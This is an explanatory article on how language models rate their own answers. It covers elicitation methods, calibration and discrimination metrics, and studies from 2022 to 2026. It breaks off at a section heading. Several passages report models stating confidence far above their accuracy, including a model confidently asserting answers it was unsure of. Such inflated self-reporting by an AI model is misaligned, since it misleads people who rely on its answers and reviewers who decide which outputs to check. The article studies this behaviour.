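# Language models' ratings of their own answers: what they measure and how far to trust them

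## What is a self-rating, and how is it scored?

A self-rating is any number or graded label that a language model gives to its own answer. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Their wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as their right ones, so people have started asking them how confident they are. Asked which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, for example, a model might answer "Jupiter" and add "90%". Other software often acts on these ratings. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) mentions systems that withhold low-confidence answers, send uncertain questions elsewhere or call in a human reviewer.

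A 90% rating means that, of all the answers the model rates at 90%, nine in ten should be right. A single answer, whether the correct "Jupiter" or an incorrect "Saturn", therefore can't show that the rating was good or bad. Checking the ratings requires many questions and an answer key. It also requires deciding what the ratings are for, because a set of ratings can be excellent in one respect and useless in another.

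A self-rating that gives the chance that an answer is correct is a stated confidence (papers usually write "verbalized confidence"). One that rates the answer's quality, such as 8 out of 10, is a self-grade. Researchers can score stated confidences by comparing them with how often the answers are correct, but to score self-grades they must first decide what a grade such as 8 should correspond to.

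### Ways of asking

In the simplest method, the model gives its answer and rating together. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, told models to give only their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. They also asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. In a two-stage version, the model first gives only its answer, then gives the probability in a second round of the same conversation. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, moved the request for a probability into a separate session. There the model receives the question with a "possible answer" and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct, without being told that the answer is its own.

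Models can also rate their answers in words instead of percentages. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases running from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". To score the phrases, they converted each one to a probability, using two methods: a social media survey in which 123 people said what probability each phrase suggested to them, and how often answers carrying each phrase had been correct on a separate set of questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) fixed the probabilities in advance. Their ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each cover a tenth of the probability scale, and the model picks one in a separate pass after seeing the question, the options and its own earlier choice.

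The AI company Anthropic developed a method called P(True), described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The method shows the model one of its own answers, labelled a "proposed answer", and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False. The rating is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as its next piece of text, regardless of what it then writes. P(True) belongs with the self-ratings because the model is judging an answer, although the number comes from its output distribution. Many commercial models do not expose these probabilities, so Tian and colleagues approximated P(True) by asking the question repeatedly and counting how often the model replied "True".

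A model can also rate whether it knows the answer before attempting one. Kadavath and colleagues called this rating P(IK), for the probability that "I know". They sampled thirty answers to each question and trained an extra output on the model to predict, from the question alone, the share that were correct. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when they put an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. They had first tried asking the model in words how confidently it could answer, with replies in steps of ten percentage points, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the trained output.

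"Know" here means only how often the model answers correctly. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with a counterexample. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 (one that is not prime, such as 15) and picks an integer at random, it will be right about three times in four. Its correct P(IK) is therefore about 75%, even if it doesn't know what a composite number is.

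Finally, a model can be asked for a mark out of ten. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023) includes a prompt for any number between 0 and 10, higher if the model knows how to answer the question. Marks are also the natural choice for essays and summaries, which have no answer key and for which "the probability that this is correct" makes little sense.

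### Signals that are not self-reports

Researchers often compare these ratings with two signals that require no question about confidence at all.

Token probability is the probability that a model assigns to the words of its answer as it writes them (a token is a word or a piece of one). It is easy to read for multiple-choice questions. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, had models reply with a single digit and took the probability of that digit right after the word "Answer:". Free text is harder because token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) pointed out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. If a claim can be phrased in fifty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the model would make the claim every time. A false sentence can also have a high probability. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate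 milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the last. Written reasoning adds a further distortion, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) observed in their experiments for *Beyond Binary Rewards*. By the time the model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually settled on that answer, so the final tokens are nearly certain.

Sample agreement is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer. If $\tilde Y$ is the original answer and $\hat Y_1,\dots,\hat Y_M$ are $M$ further answers to the same question, Xiong and colleagues compute

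$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat Y_i = \tilde Y],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This observes what the model does and asks it for no opinion. The weakness is that a model can repeat a mistake. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put the same trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and drew three extra answers to each. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors, and two of Sonnet's eight, had the unanimous support of the extra answers. The numbers are small, but they are enough to show that agreement and correctness can come apart on exactly the questions where a warning would help.

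Much of the interest in self-ratings is practical. A model can state its confidence in a few extra words, whereas vendors often withhold access to token probabilities, and measuring agreement between samples requires the model to answer each question several times.

### Calibration, discrimination and the scores for each

Suppose a model answers $N$ questions. Let $q_i$ be the confidence it states in answer $i$, a number between 0 and 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

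Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Ratings are perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, a share $p$ of the answers rated $p$ is correct:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid q = p) = p.$$

With a finite set of answers one has to lump similar ratings together. The usual summary, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

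$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Damani and colleagues use this form with ten bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe squaring the gaps, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

Discrimination is the ability of ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their absolute level. The standard measure is AUROC. Take every pair made of one correct and one wrong answer, and count how often the correct one has the higher rating, with half a point for ties. If $n_1$ answers are correct and $n_0$ are wrong,

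$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[q_i > q_j] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[q_i = q_j]\Bigr).$$

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones. To draw the curve, one slides a cut-off along the confidence scale and plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it.

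The Brier score, borrowed from weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i - y_i)^2.$$

It responds to calibration and discrimination at once, which has a drawback. Suppose two raters each answer ten questions and each get six right. Rater A rates every answer at 60%, while Rater B rates its right answers at 95% and its wrong ones at 85%.

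| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the six right answers | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the four wrong answers | 60% | 85% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | 31 points |
| ECE with ten equal-width bins | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Rater A's average confidence equals its accuracy exactly, but all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Rater B's average confidence is 91% against an accuracy of 60%, a gap of 31 points. Its ECE is even larger, because the 85% answers fall in a separate bin and are all wrong. Yet it rates every right answer above every wrong one. Rater A has the better Brier score, even though its ratings contain no information about which answers are wrong. Rater B would have scored better, at 0.25, by rating every answer 50%.

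A little algebra shows where the points go. Group the answers by the number the rater gave, and let group $k$ have $n_k$ answers, confidence $q_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,a_k(1-a_k).$$

The left-hand sum measures miscalibration, and the right-hand sum measures the mixture of right and wrong answers within each group. All of Rater A's 0.24 comes from the mixture, and all of Rater B's 0.29 comes from miscalibration.

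Rater B's fault can be fixed, whereas no relabelling can help Rater A. Someone who learns from a few labelled questions that Rater B's 85% means "wrong" can discard those answers and keep the rest, or relabel 95 as 100 and 85 as 0 and get a Brier score of zero. Researchers routinely make this kind of repair. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, fitted a single rescaling constant for token probabilities on a thousand separate questions. The rescaling reduces ECE but doesn't change the order of the confidences, and so doesn't change the AUROC. Discrimination is what matters for deciding which answers to check, but a hospital deciding whether a tool is accurate enough to use at all needs the overall level of confidence to be right, and on that question Rater A is accurate and Rater B is badly misleading.

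Rater A is realistic, too. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-4, when told to reason step by step through grade-school arithmetic problems, got 93.6% of them right and rated its confidence in every answer at 100%. Its ECE was 0.064, which looks close to ideal. Tian and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a system that guesses at random on questions with two possible answers and always reports 50% has a perfect ECE.

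A rater can't improve its expected Brier score by misreporting its confidence. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct and the rater reports $q$, the expected score is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $q = p$. A score that rewards honest reporting in this way is called a proper scoring rule, and this property later made the Brier score attractive as a training reward. ECE lacks this property, because a rater can bring its ECE to zero by reporting its average accuracy for every answer.

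Mistakes in the answer key affect all of these measures. When Meyer and colleagues inspected every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong, they found four correct ones for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet, including "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Fixing those and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to about 91%. When the key is faulty, a correct answer with a high rating looks like overconfidence, and a few such cases can make a model that errs nine times in a hundred look much worse than it is.

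Psychologists have parallel terms. In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and calibration "metacognitive calibration". Metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking and using the result to decide what to do. They also describe meta-d′, a measure psychologists designed to separate the quality of confidence ratings from ability at the task.

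### Reliability and validity

The scores above compare ratings with outcomes. Self-ratings can also be judged by two standards that psychologists apply to any measuring instrument: reliability, which is whether it gives the same number when a measurement is repeated, and validity, which is whether that number measures what people take it to measure.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) applies several forms of reliability to language models. Test-retest reliability is consistency when the same prompt is given again, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts that mean the same thing. Meyer and colleagues in effect tested parallel-forms reliability. They held each answer fixed and asked for its rating again in two ways, once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once as the probability of being wrong. Ratings moved by 0.04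 to 0.08 on average, and the wording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. A system that released only answers rated above 0.8 would have released those answers under one wording and withheld them under another.

Poor reliability also limits what a validity study can find. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that if a measure has a test-retest reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$, because noise in the measure makes any real relationship look weaker.

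High reliability doesn't guarantee that ratings are informative, since Rater A gives the same number every time. Before interpreting a clinical questionnaire, clinicians check whether the respondent ticked "true" throughout. Cacioli adapts this check for models. A model answers each question, then chooses to keep or withdraw its answer. Cacioli computes the share of wrong answers the model kept and the share of correct answers it withdrew. These shares distinguish a model that keeps everything from one that withdraws everything, although both have an AUROC of 0.5. Of 20 recent models tested on 452 two-option questions, 15 passed, four had inconclusive results, and DeepSeek-R1 failed because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers.

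When Cacioli reran the screen on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 verdicts reproduced reliably, partly because good models make few mistakes. The screen can certify that a model keeps its wrong answers indiscriminately only if the model gives at least 35 of them, and half of the models gave fewer. An earlier version of the study reported that DeepSeek-R1's confidence was inversely related to its accuracy. Cacioli later traced this result to software that had logged 71 refusals to answer as confident errors.

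Passing such a screen shows only that the ratings vary with correctness, which is a modest kind of validity. It doesn't show that a rating of "90%" means the model has examined its own knowledge and found it solid, as many people assume. A rating could predict correctness very well without such an examination, for example because it reflects how hard the question would be for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues themselves raised this possibility about P(IK).

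### The founding papers, 2022 to 2024

The idea of a confidence in words dates from May 2022, when Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to add one to its answers on simple arithmetic. Their training labels were rough, because they measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of problem and used that percentage as the correct confidence for every problem of that type. An easy problem such as $10 \times 10 = 100$ could therefore be given a low confidence merely because two-digit multiplication is hard for GPT-3 in general. After training on addition and subtraction, the model could rate its answers well on some new kinds of problem but not others. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its Brier score was 0.22, better than token probability at 0.37 and a constant guess at 0.34. On multiplication and division it scored 0.16,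 no better than a constant guess and worse than token probability at 0.10.

Kadavath and colleagues followed in July with a broader study of models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Most had been trained only to continue text, with no further training as assistants. Their probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated as long as the options were labelled with letters, and calibration improved with size. P(True) was weaker without worked examples in the prompt, where it stayed near 50%, but it improved when the model saw some examples and several of its own alternative answers. P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia, but when trained only on trivia, it fell to 0.61 on completing passages from stories.

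By 2023 most people were using chat models, which companies tune with human feedback, and there was evidence that this tuning worsens the calibration of token probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested whether it also worsens the calibration of the confidence that models state in words. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.02, against 0.08 for its answer probabilities. On science exam questions, stated confidence was only slightly better calibrated when the prompt asked for one guess (0.20 against 0.22), but much better when it asked for four (0.06). GPT-4's token probabilities were not available, so Tian and colleagues estimated its answer probabilities from ten sampled answers, which is closer to measuring sample agreement than token probability.

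Xiong and colleagues, in a paper released a month later and presented at a conference in 2024, reported much worse results. Across eight sets of questions, many of them in arithmetic, logic and law, the models' stated confidences clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five. GPT-4's average ECE was 0.18 and its average AUROC was 0.63. GPT-3's were 0.52 and 0.51, so its ratings were barely better than chance at picking out errors. Sample agreement did better, at least on some tasks. With five sampled answers, it raised GPT-3.5's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93 on arithmetic word problems, but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on professional law.

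The two 2023 papers conflict less than they seem to. The main result in Tian and colleagues was about calibration, while the most discouraging numbers in Xiong and colleagues were about discrimination, and Tian and colleagues had themselves warned that ECE "completely fails to capture" discrimination. A model that rates nearly everything between 80% and 100% will look well calibrated wherever it gets 80% to 100% of the answers right, and GPT-4 was good at trivia. That can explain only part of GPT-4's good calibration, because the paper also found that it chose markedly weaker phrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, so its ratings were not a fixed habit.

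## Do self-ratings separate right answers from wrong ones?

Recent models' ratings separate right answers from wrong ones well on short factual questions. On harder material they do so less well, and the ratings are often far too high even where they still separate the two to some extent. Most of the evidence dates from 2026 and covers models from GPT-4 and Llama 2 to GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so it matters which model a figure comes from.

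### Short factual questions

The most favourable figures come from the September 2026 trivia experiment by Meyer and colleagues with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which used 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard collection. Each model gave a short answer and a confidence in one reply. In a second request, the model saw its answer again and wrote down P(True) as a number. After the corrections to the answer key, 99 questions remained, with these AUROCs:

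| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), asked for afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement of three extra answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

An AUROC of 0.95 means a right answer outranks a wrong one in about 19 out of 20 pairs. The stated confidences were also close to calibrated, with ECEs of 0.03 for DeepSeek and 0.05 for Sonnet. DeepSeek's P(True) was underconfident, averaging 78% when 91% of the answers were right, but it still ranked the answers well.

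Sample agreement did much worse. For DeepSeek the reason is the four errors, out of nine, that had unanimous support. Against one of those, the best a right answer can do is tie, which earns half a point. Even if every right answer had unanimous support, the AUROC could not exceed

$$\tfrac{5}{9}\times 1 + \tfrac{4}{9}\times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.78,$$

and the observed 0.765 is almost at that limit. The repeated mistakes included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance. Averaging agreement with stated confidence helped DeepSeek a little and hurt Sonnet a little, and neither change was larger than chance could produce.

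All of these AUROCs rest on only 17 wrong answers. If a single DeepSeek error moved from below all the right answers to above them, its AUROC would fall by a ninth, or 0.11, so the differences between 0.92 and 0.97 in the table mean very little. Meyer and colleagues also reworded the request while holding the answers fixed. One of the two rewordings raised DeepSeek's AUROC for P(True) from 0.920 to 0.944, and both lowered Sonnet's, from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. These changes also mean very little, because one or two errors moving in the ranking could produce them. Kumaran and colleagues found lower AUROCs for stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, so 0.95 is better read as a good result than as a typical one.

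Meyer and colleagues also tested longer text by having DeepSeek Flash write five separate claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers read them and found that 15 were supported or couldn't be settled from the article. That left 83 supported claims, five contradicted and 12 unsettled. DeepSeek's average confidence was 92% in the supported claims and 83% in the contradicted ones, and the AUROC was 0.884. One of the five false claims had a confidence of at least 90%. Five false claims are too few for a precise estimate, but a reader who trusted every claim rated above 80% could easily have accepted a false one.

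### Problems the model mostly fails

DeepSeek and Sonnet answered nine in ten trivia questions correctly. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite situation, in which nearly every attempt fails. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces with differential equations. They told it to choose conjectures it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and to give a probability of success for each before attempting it. These forecasts are closer to P(IK) than to ratings of finished answers.

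Copies of the model then worked on the list until 1 September 2026, searching the literature, running computations and reviewing one another's arguments. Every solution came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Eight of the hundred conjectures already had solutions when the model made its forecasts, and five had faulty statements, which left 87. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine.

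The model's average forecast was 62% against a success rate of 10%, and its ECE was 0.51. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25 and 10% every time about 0.09. Yet its AUROC was 0.714. It settled three of the 61 conjectures it had rated below 70% and six of the 26 it had rated at 70% or above. A mathematician with time for only 26 attempts would have gained a lot by following the ranking, but would have expected at least 18 successes from the forecasts instead of six.

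The high forecasts often reflected real mathematical structure that the model could use. They were wrong when the model treated a promising reduction as most of a proof. The model gave its only 90% forecast to a conjecture about minimal hypersurfaces, which it reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

With nine successes and 78 failures, the usual formula gives the AUROC of 0.714 a standard error of about 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. The nine successes were also not all independent, since one argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three. This makes the evidence for ranking ability suggestive at best. There is overwhelming evidence of overconfidence, however. If the forecasts had been accurate and the problems independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would have been about one in $10^{24}$.

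### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI publishes its leaderboard, which includes a root-mean-square calibration error for many models, computed from their stated confidence. This is like ECE, except that Scale AI squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. The first two columns of numbers below show Scale AI's figures for 18 February 2026, as given in the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

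| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 89% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84% |

The last column follows from the other two. A root-mean-square gap is never smaller than the average gap, so a model's average confidence can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error. If the model gives nearly every answer the same rating, its average confidence is close to that maximum.

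The ceilings vary much less than the accuracies. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy is 40 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's and its calibration error is 33 points lower, which is roughly what would happen if a model answered more questions correctly but rated itself as before. A falling calibration error on a hard test is therefore weak evidence that a model rates its answers more carefully. The leaderboard's figure also doesn't measure discrimination.

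Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the exam. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) compares results before and after a systematic revision of the questions and answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on the full set rose from 40% to 48%, and calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised items alone, accuracy rose from 19% to 49% and calibration error fell from 74 to 45. In both cases the error fell by almost as much as the accuracy rose, again as we would expect if the ratings stay near the top of the scale whatever the question. Faulty items account for a good part of the original calibration error, but the 45 or 49 that remains after the revision is still very large.

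### One model on several tasks

Calibration depends on the task as much as on the model. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models that accept both images and text judged whether portraits were natural or AI-made. Most of the models in the June 2026 group were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, averaged 87.5% confidence but only 58.3% accuracy. The leading models added in July were nearly calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.

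The Ultra version of the same model was 51 points too confident on the conjectures. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests models from six laboratories on question answering with tools. The models routinely rated their confidence at 90% to 100% but were right far less often. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its ratings in that range, while Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely.

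On the portraits, the models were less impressive at separating right answers from wrong ones than at calibration. Among the July models, the largest difference between average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones was 12.4 points. Among the June models, the largest was 7.8 points, and most were near zero. A July model's rating therefore gives some indication of whether its answer about a single portrait is right, while a typical June model's gives almost none.

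Developers' own reports are less numerical about closed-book questions, which a model answers without a search engine. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document describing the model's tests and risks), Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports how the model chooses between answering and abstaining, which is a self-rating with two levels. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

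### Stated confidence and the model's other signals

A rating might be poor because the model has no better information, or because the information gets lost when the model turns it into a number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a loss by comparing stated confidence with token probability in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. They tested 30 open-weight models (which anyone can download and inspect) from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, from Llama 2 to Qwen3. Most have 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results describe small and mostly older models. Eight of the ten tasks involved choosing among fixed options, such as deciding whether a sentence is grammatical or which misspelling of a band's name is funny. Each model rated its choice from 0 to 10.

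Zhang and colleagues averaged the two kinds of confidence for each combination of task, model and prompt, and found a correlation of 0.48 between the averages. Across individual questions within a combination, the mean correlation was only 0.135, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation. The averages could show that a model's confidence is higher on one task than on another, but they could not show which of its answers to check.

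Bunched values explain much of the weak correlation between ratings and token probability. Smaller base models (those with no further training as assistants) often gave 8 or 10 to nearly every answer, and ratings that vary so little can't track token probability. In larger instruction-tuned models (those with that further training), the token probabilities bunched close to 1. Results from the newer Qwen models suggest the same explanation. Between the 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points out of ten. Across the Qwen models as a group, the correlation between ratings and token probability fell from 0.34 to 0.22.

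A model can use the whole rating scale and still rate most of its answers too high or too low. In the statistical models that Zhang and colleagues fitted, a wider spread of ratings went with a higher correlation but also with larger gaps between the ratings and the token probabilities.

Instruction tuning had a similarly mixed effect. Tuned models had a slightly higher correlation across questions than their base versions (0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance). But their stated confidence was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.287 against 0.191. Part of that difference may come from the prompts. The base models' prompts included two worked examples with middling ratings, such as 5 and 6, which may have lowered those models' own ratings. The tuned models' prompts had no worked examples, only formatting instructions with a sample score of 2.

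These findings conflict less with Meyer and colleagues' than they seem to. Correlation with token probability and AUROC for correctness measure different things, and a rating could be uncorrelated with the token probabilities and still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The models are also several generations apart. Zhang and colleagues also found trivia the easier case. For free-text answers, they compared the ratings with the variety of meanings among five sampled answers, and the two matched better on TriviaQA than on questions about a passage in a conversation.

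Even weak ratings can help. In a small extra experiment, Zhang and colleagues drew 16 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by the model's own score from 0 to 10 raised accuracy to 78.3%. Using three verbal levels instead, from "Uncertain" to "Very confident", raised it only to 75.3%, perhaps because a coarser scale discards more of the ranking.

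*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research, 2026) instead compares a model's confidence with how consistently it gives the same answer. The paper calls a match between the two "faithful" calibration, as distinct from "factual" calibration, in which confidence matches accuracy. On a faithfulness scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten sets of questions, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. The scores measure verbal hedging, such as "I think" or "possibly", and the models had a prompt designed to make their hedging more faithful. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from 2024, scored 0.67 with the same kind of prompt, so greater general ability had brought little improvement in faithfulness.

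Someone who asks a model "how sure are you?" may want to know how settled its answer is, and a model that scores low on that scale misinforms them. But unfaithful ratings may be more useful for catching errors. In the trivia experiment, DeepSeek's AUROC would have fallen from 0.956 to 0.765 if its ratings had exactly matched the agreement between samples.

### Chatbots compared with people

In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a comparison of chatbots with people. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, Bittel reports that people and four chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted American football games and Academy Awards, and guessed what hand-drawn sketches showed. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini), and Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku. The researchers collected data over two years and followed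 the models through their updates, but newer versions had replaced all four by the end of 2026.

People and chatbots estimated how many questions they would get right, and afterwards how many they had got right. Both were overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, a person who had predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically lower the estimate to about 16, whereas the chatbots tended to become more overconfident if their confidence changed at all. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 sketches on average, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40. GPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did, and Sonnet was the least overconfident overall.

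A model that estimates its total badly could still have lower confidence in the sketches it got wrong. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, an early poster from the same project by Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), compares confidence with accuracy for the football predictions. ChatGPT's average confidence matched its accuracy, Bard's was somewhat too high, and people's was slightly too low. To measure how well confidence separated right predictions from wrong ones, Cash and colleagues used gamma, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the separation is perfect. Every group scored between 0.05 and 0.24, with no reliable difference between people and chatbots, even though people were better at revising their totals. Football games are hard to predict, so both people and chatbots may have had little basis for being more confident in some predictions than in others.

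### Why the studies disagree

In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite three studies that credit models with something like self-monitoring and three, including the one from Carnegie Mellon, that find the models' confidence judgements far from adequate. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) attributes part of the conflict to differences in method, since some researchers ask models for their confidence and others infer it from the models' behaviour. Even among studies that ask, the result can depend on the choice of questions.

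Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other half are so hard that it guesses among four options and gets 25% right. If the model rates every easy question at 95% and every hard one at 25%, its AUROC is about 0.86, even though its ratings don't separate right answers from wrong ones within either half. On the easy half alone, the same ratings have an AUROC of 0.5. Two researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about this model without either making a mistake, if one tested it on questions of mixed difficulty and the other on questions of similar difficulty.

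*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has much of this structure. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions fall into four equal groups: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered each question three times. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and GPT-5 at its standard setting scored 0.117. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, behind Google's older 2.5 models.

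The top scores reflect some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so the best Brier score it could have had by giving every answer the same rating is $0.827 \times 0.173 \approx 0.143$. Its actual score was 0.04 better. But some of that gain surely came from recognising the unknowable questions, where the better models mostly gave a rating of 25%. Recognising them is useful, because a model that invents the colour of a kiosk with 95% confidence is dangerous, but it is much easier than noticing a slip in one's own arithmetic.

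The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, had a Brier score of 0.105, practically the same as Gemini's, with only 70.5% of the answers right. A fixed rating at that accuracy would score 0.208 at best, so the tester's ratings improved the score by about 0.10, more than twice Gemini's gain. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the comparison shows how a model can match a person's Brier score by getting more answers right while being worse at telling which of its answers are wrong.

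A misleading question can also make a model more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, six models tried to identify the work of a teenage author. Several treated writing style as evidence of age, and one item was built so that style pointed to the wrong person. The models that made this error most severely stated confidences between 73% and 88%. Five of the six models were no more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, and GPT-4o, Gemini and Grok were more confident in wrong ones. The misleading cue had produced both the answer and the confidence in it. A reviewer who checked only those three models' low-confidence answers would have checked the better answers and missed the worse ones.

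## How can self-monitoring be measured apart from ability?

AUROC tends to rise with ability, which is a drawback in a measure of self-monitoring. A model that is strong in a subject makes most of its errors on questions where it was uncertain, so its right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart. A model that can only guess between two options is right half the time by chance, and self-monitoring could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) use this extreme case to show that ability limits how informative confidence ratings can be.

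If one model has a higher AUROC than another, it may just be better at the task. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare people. They work out how informative a person's ratings could be at best, given that person's ability, and compare the actual ratings with that limit.

### Signal detection theory

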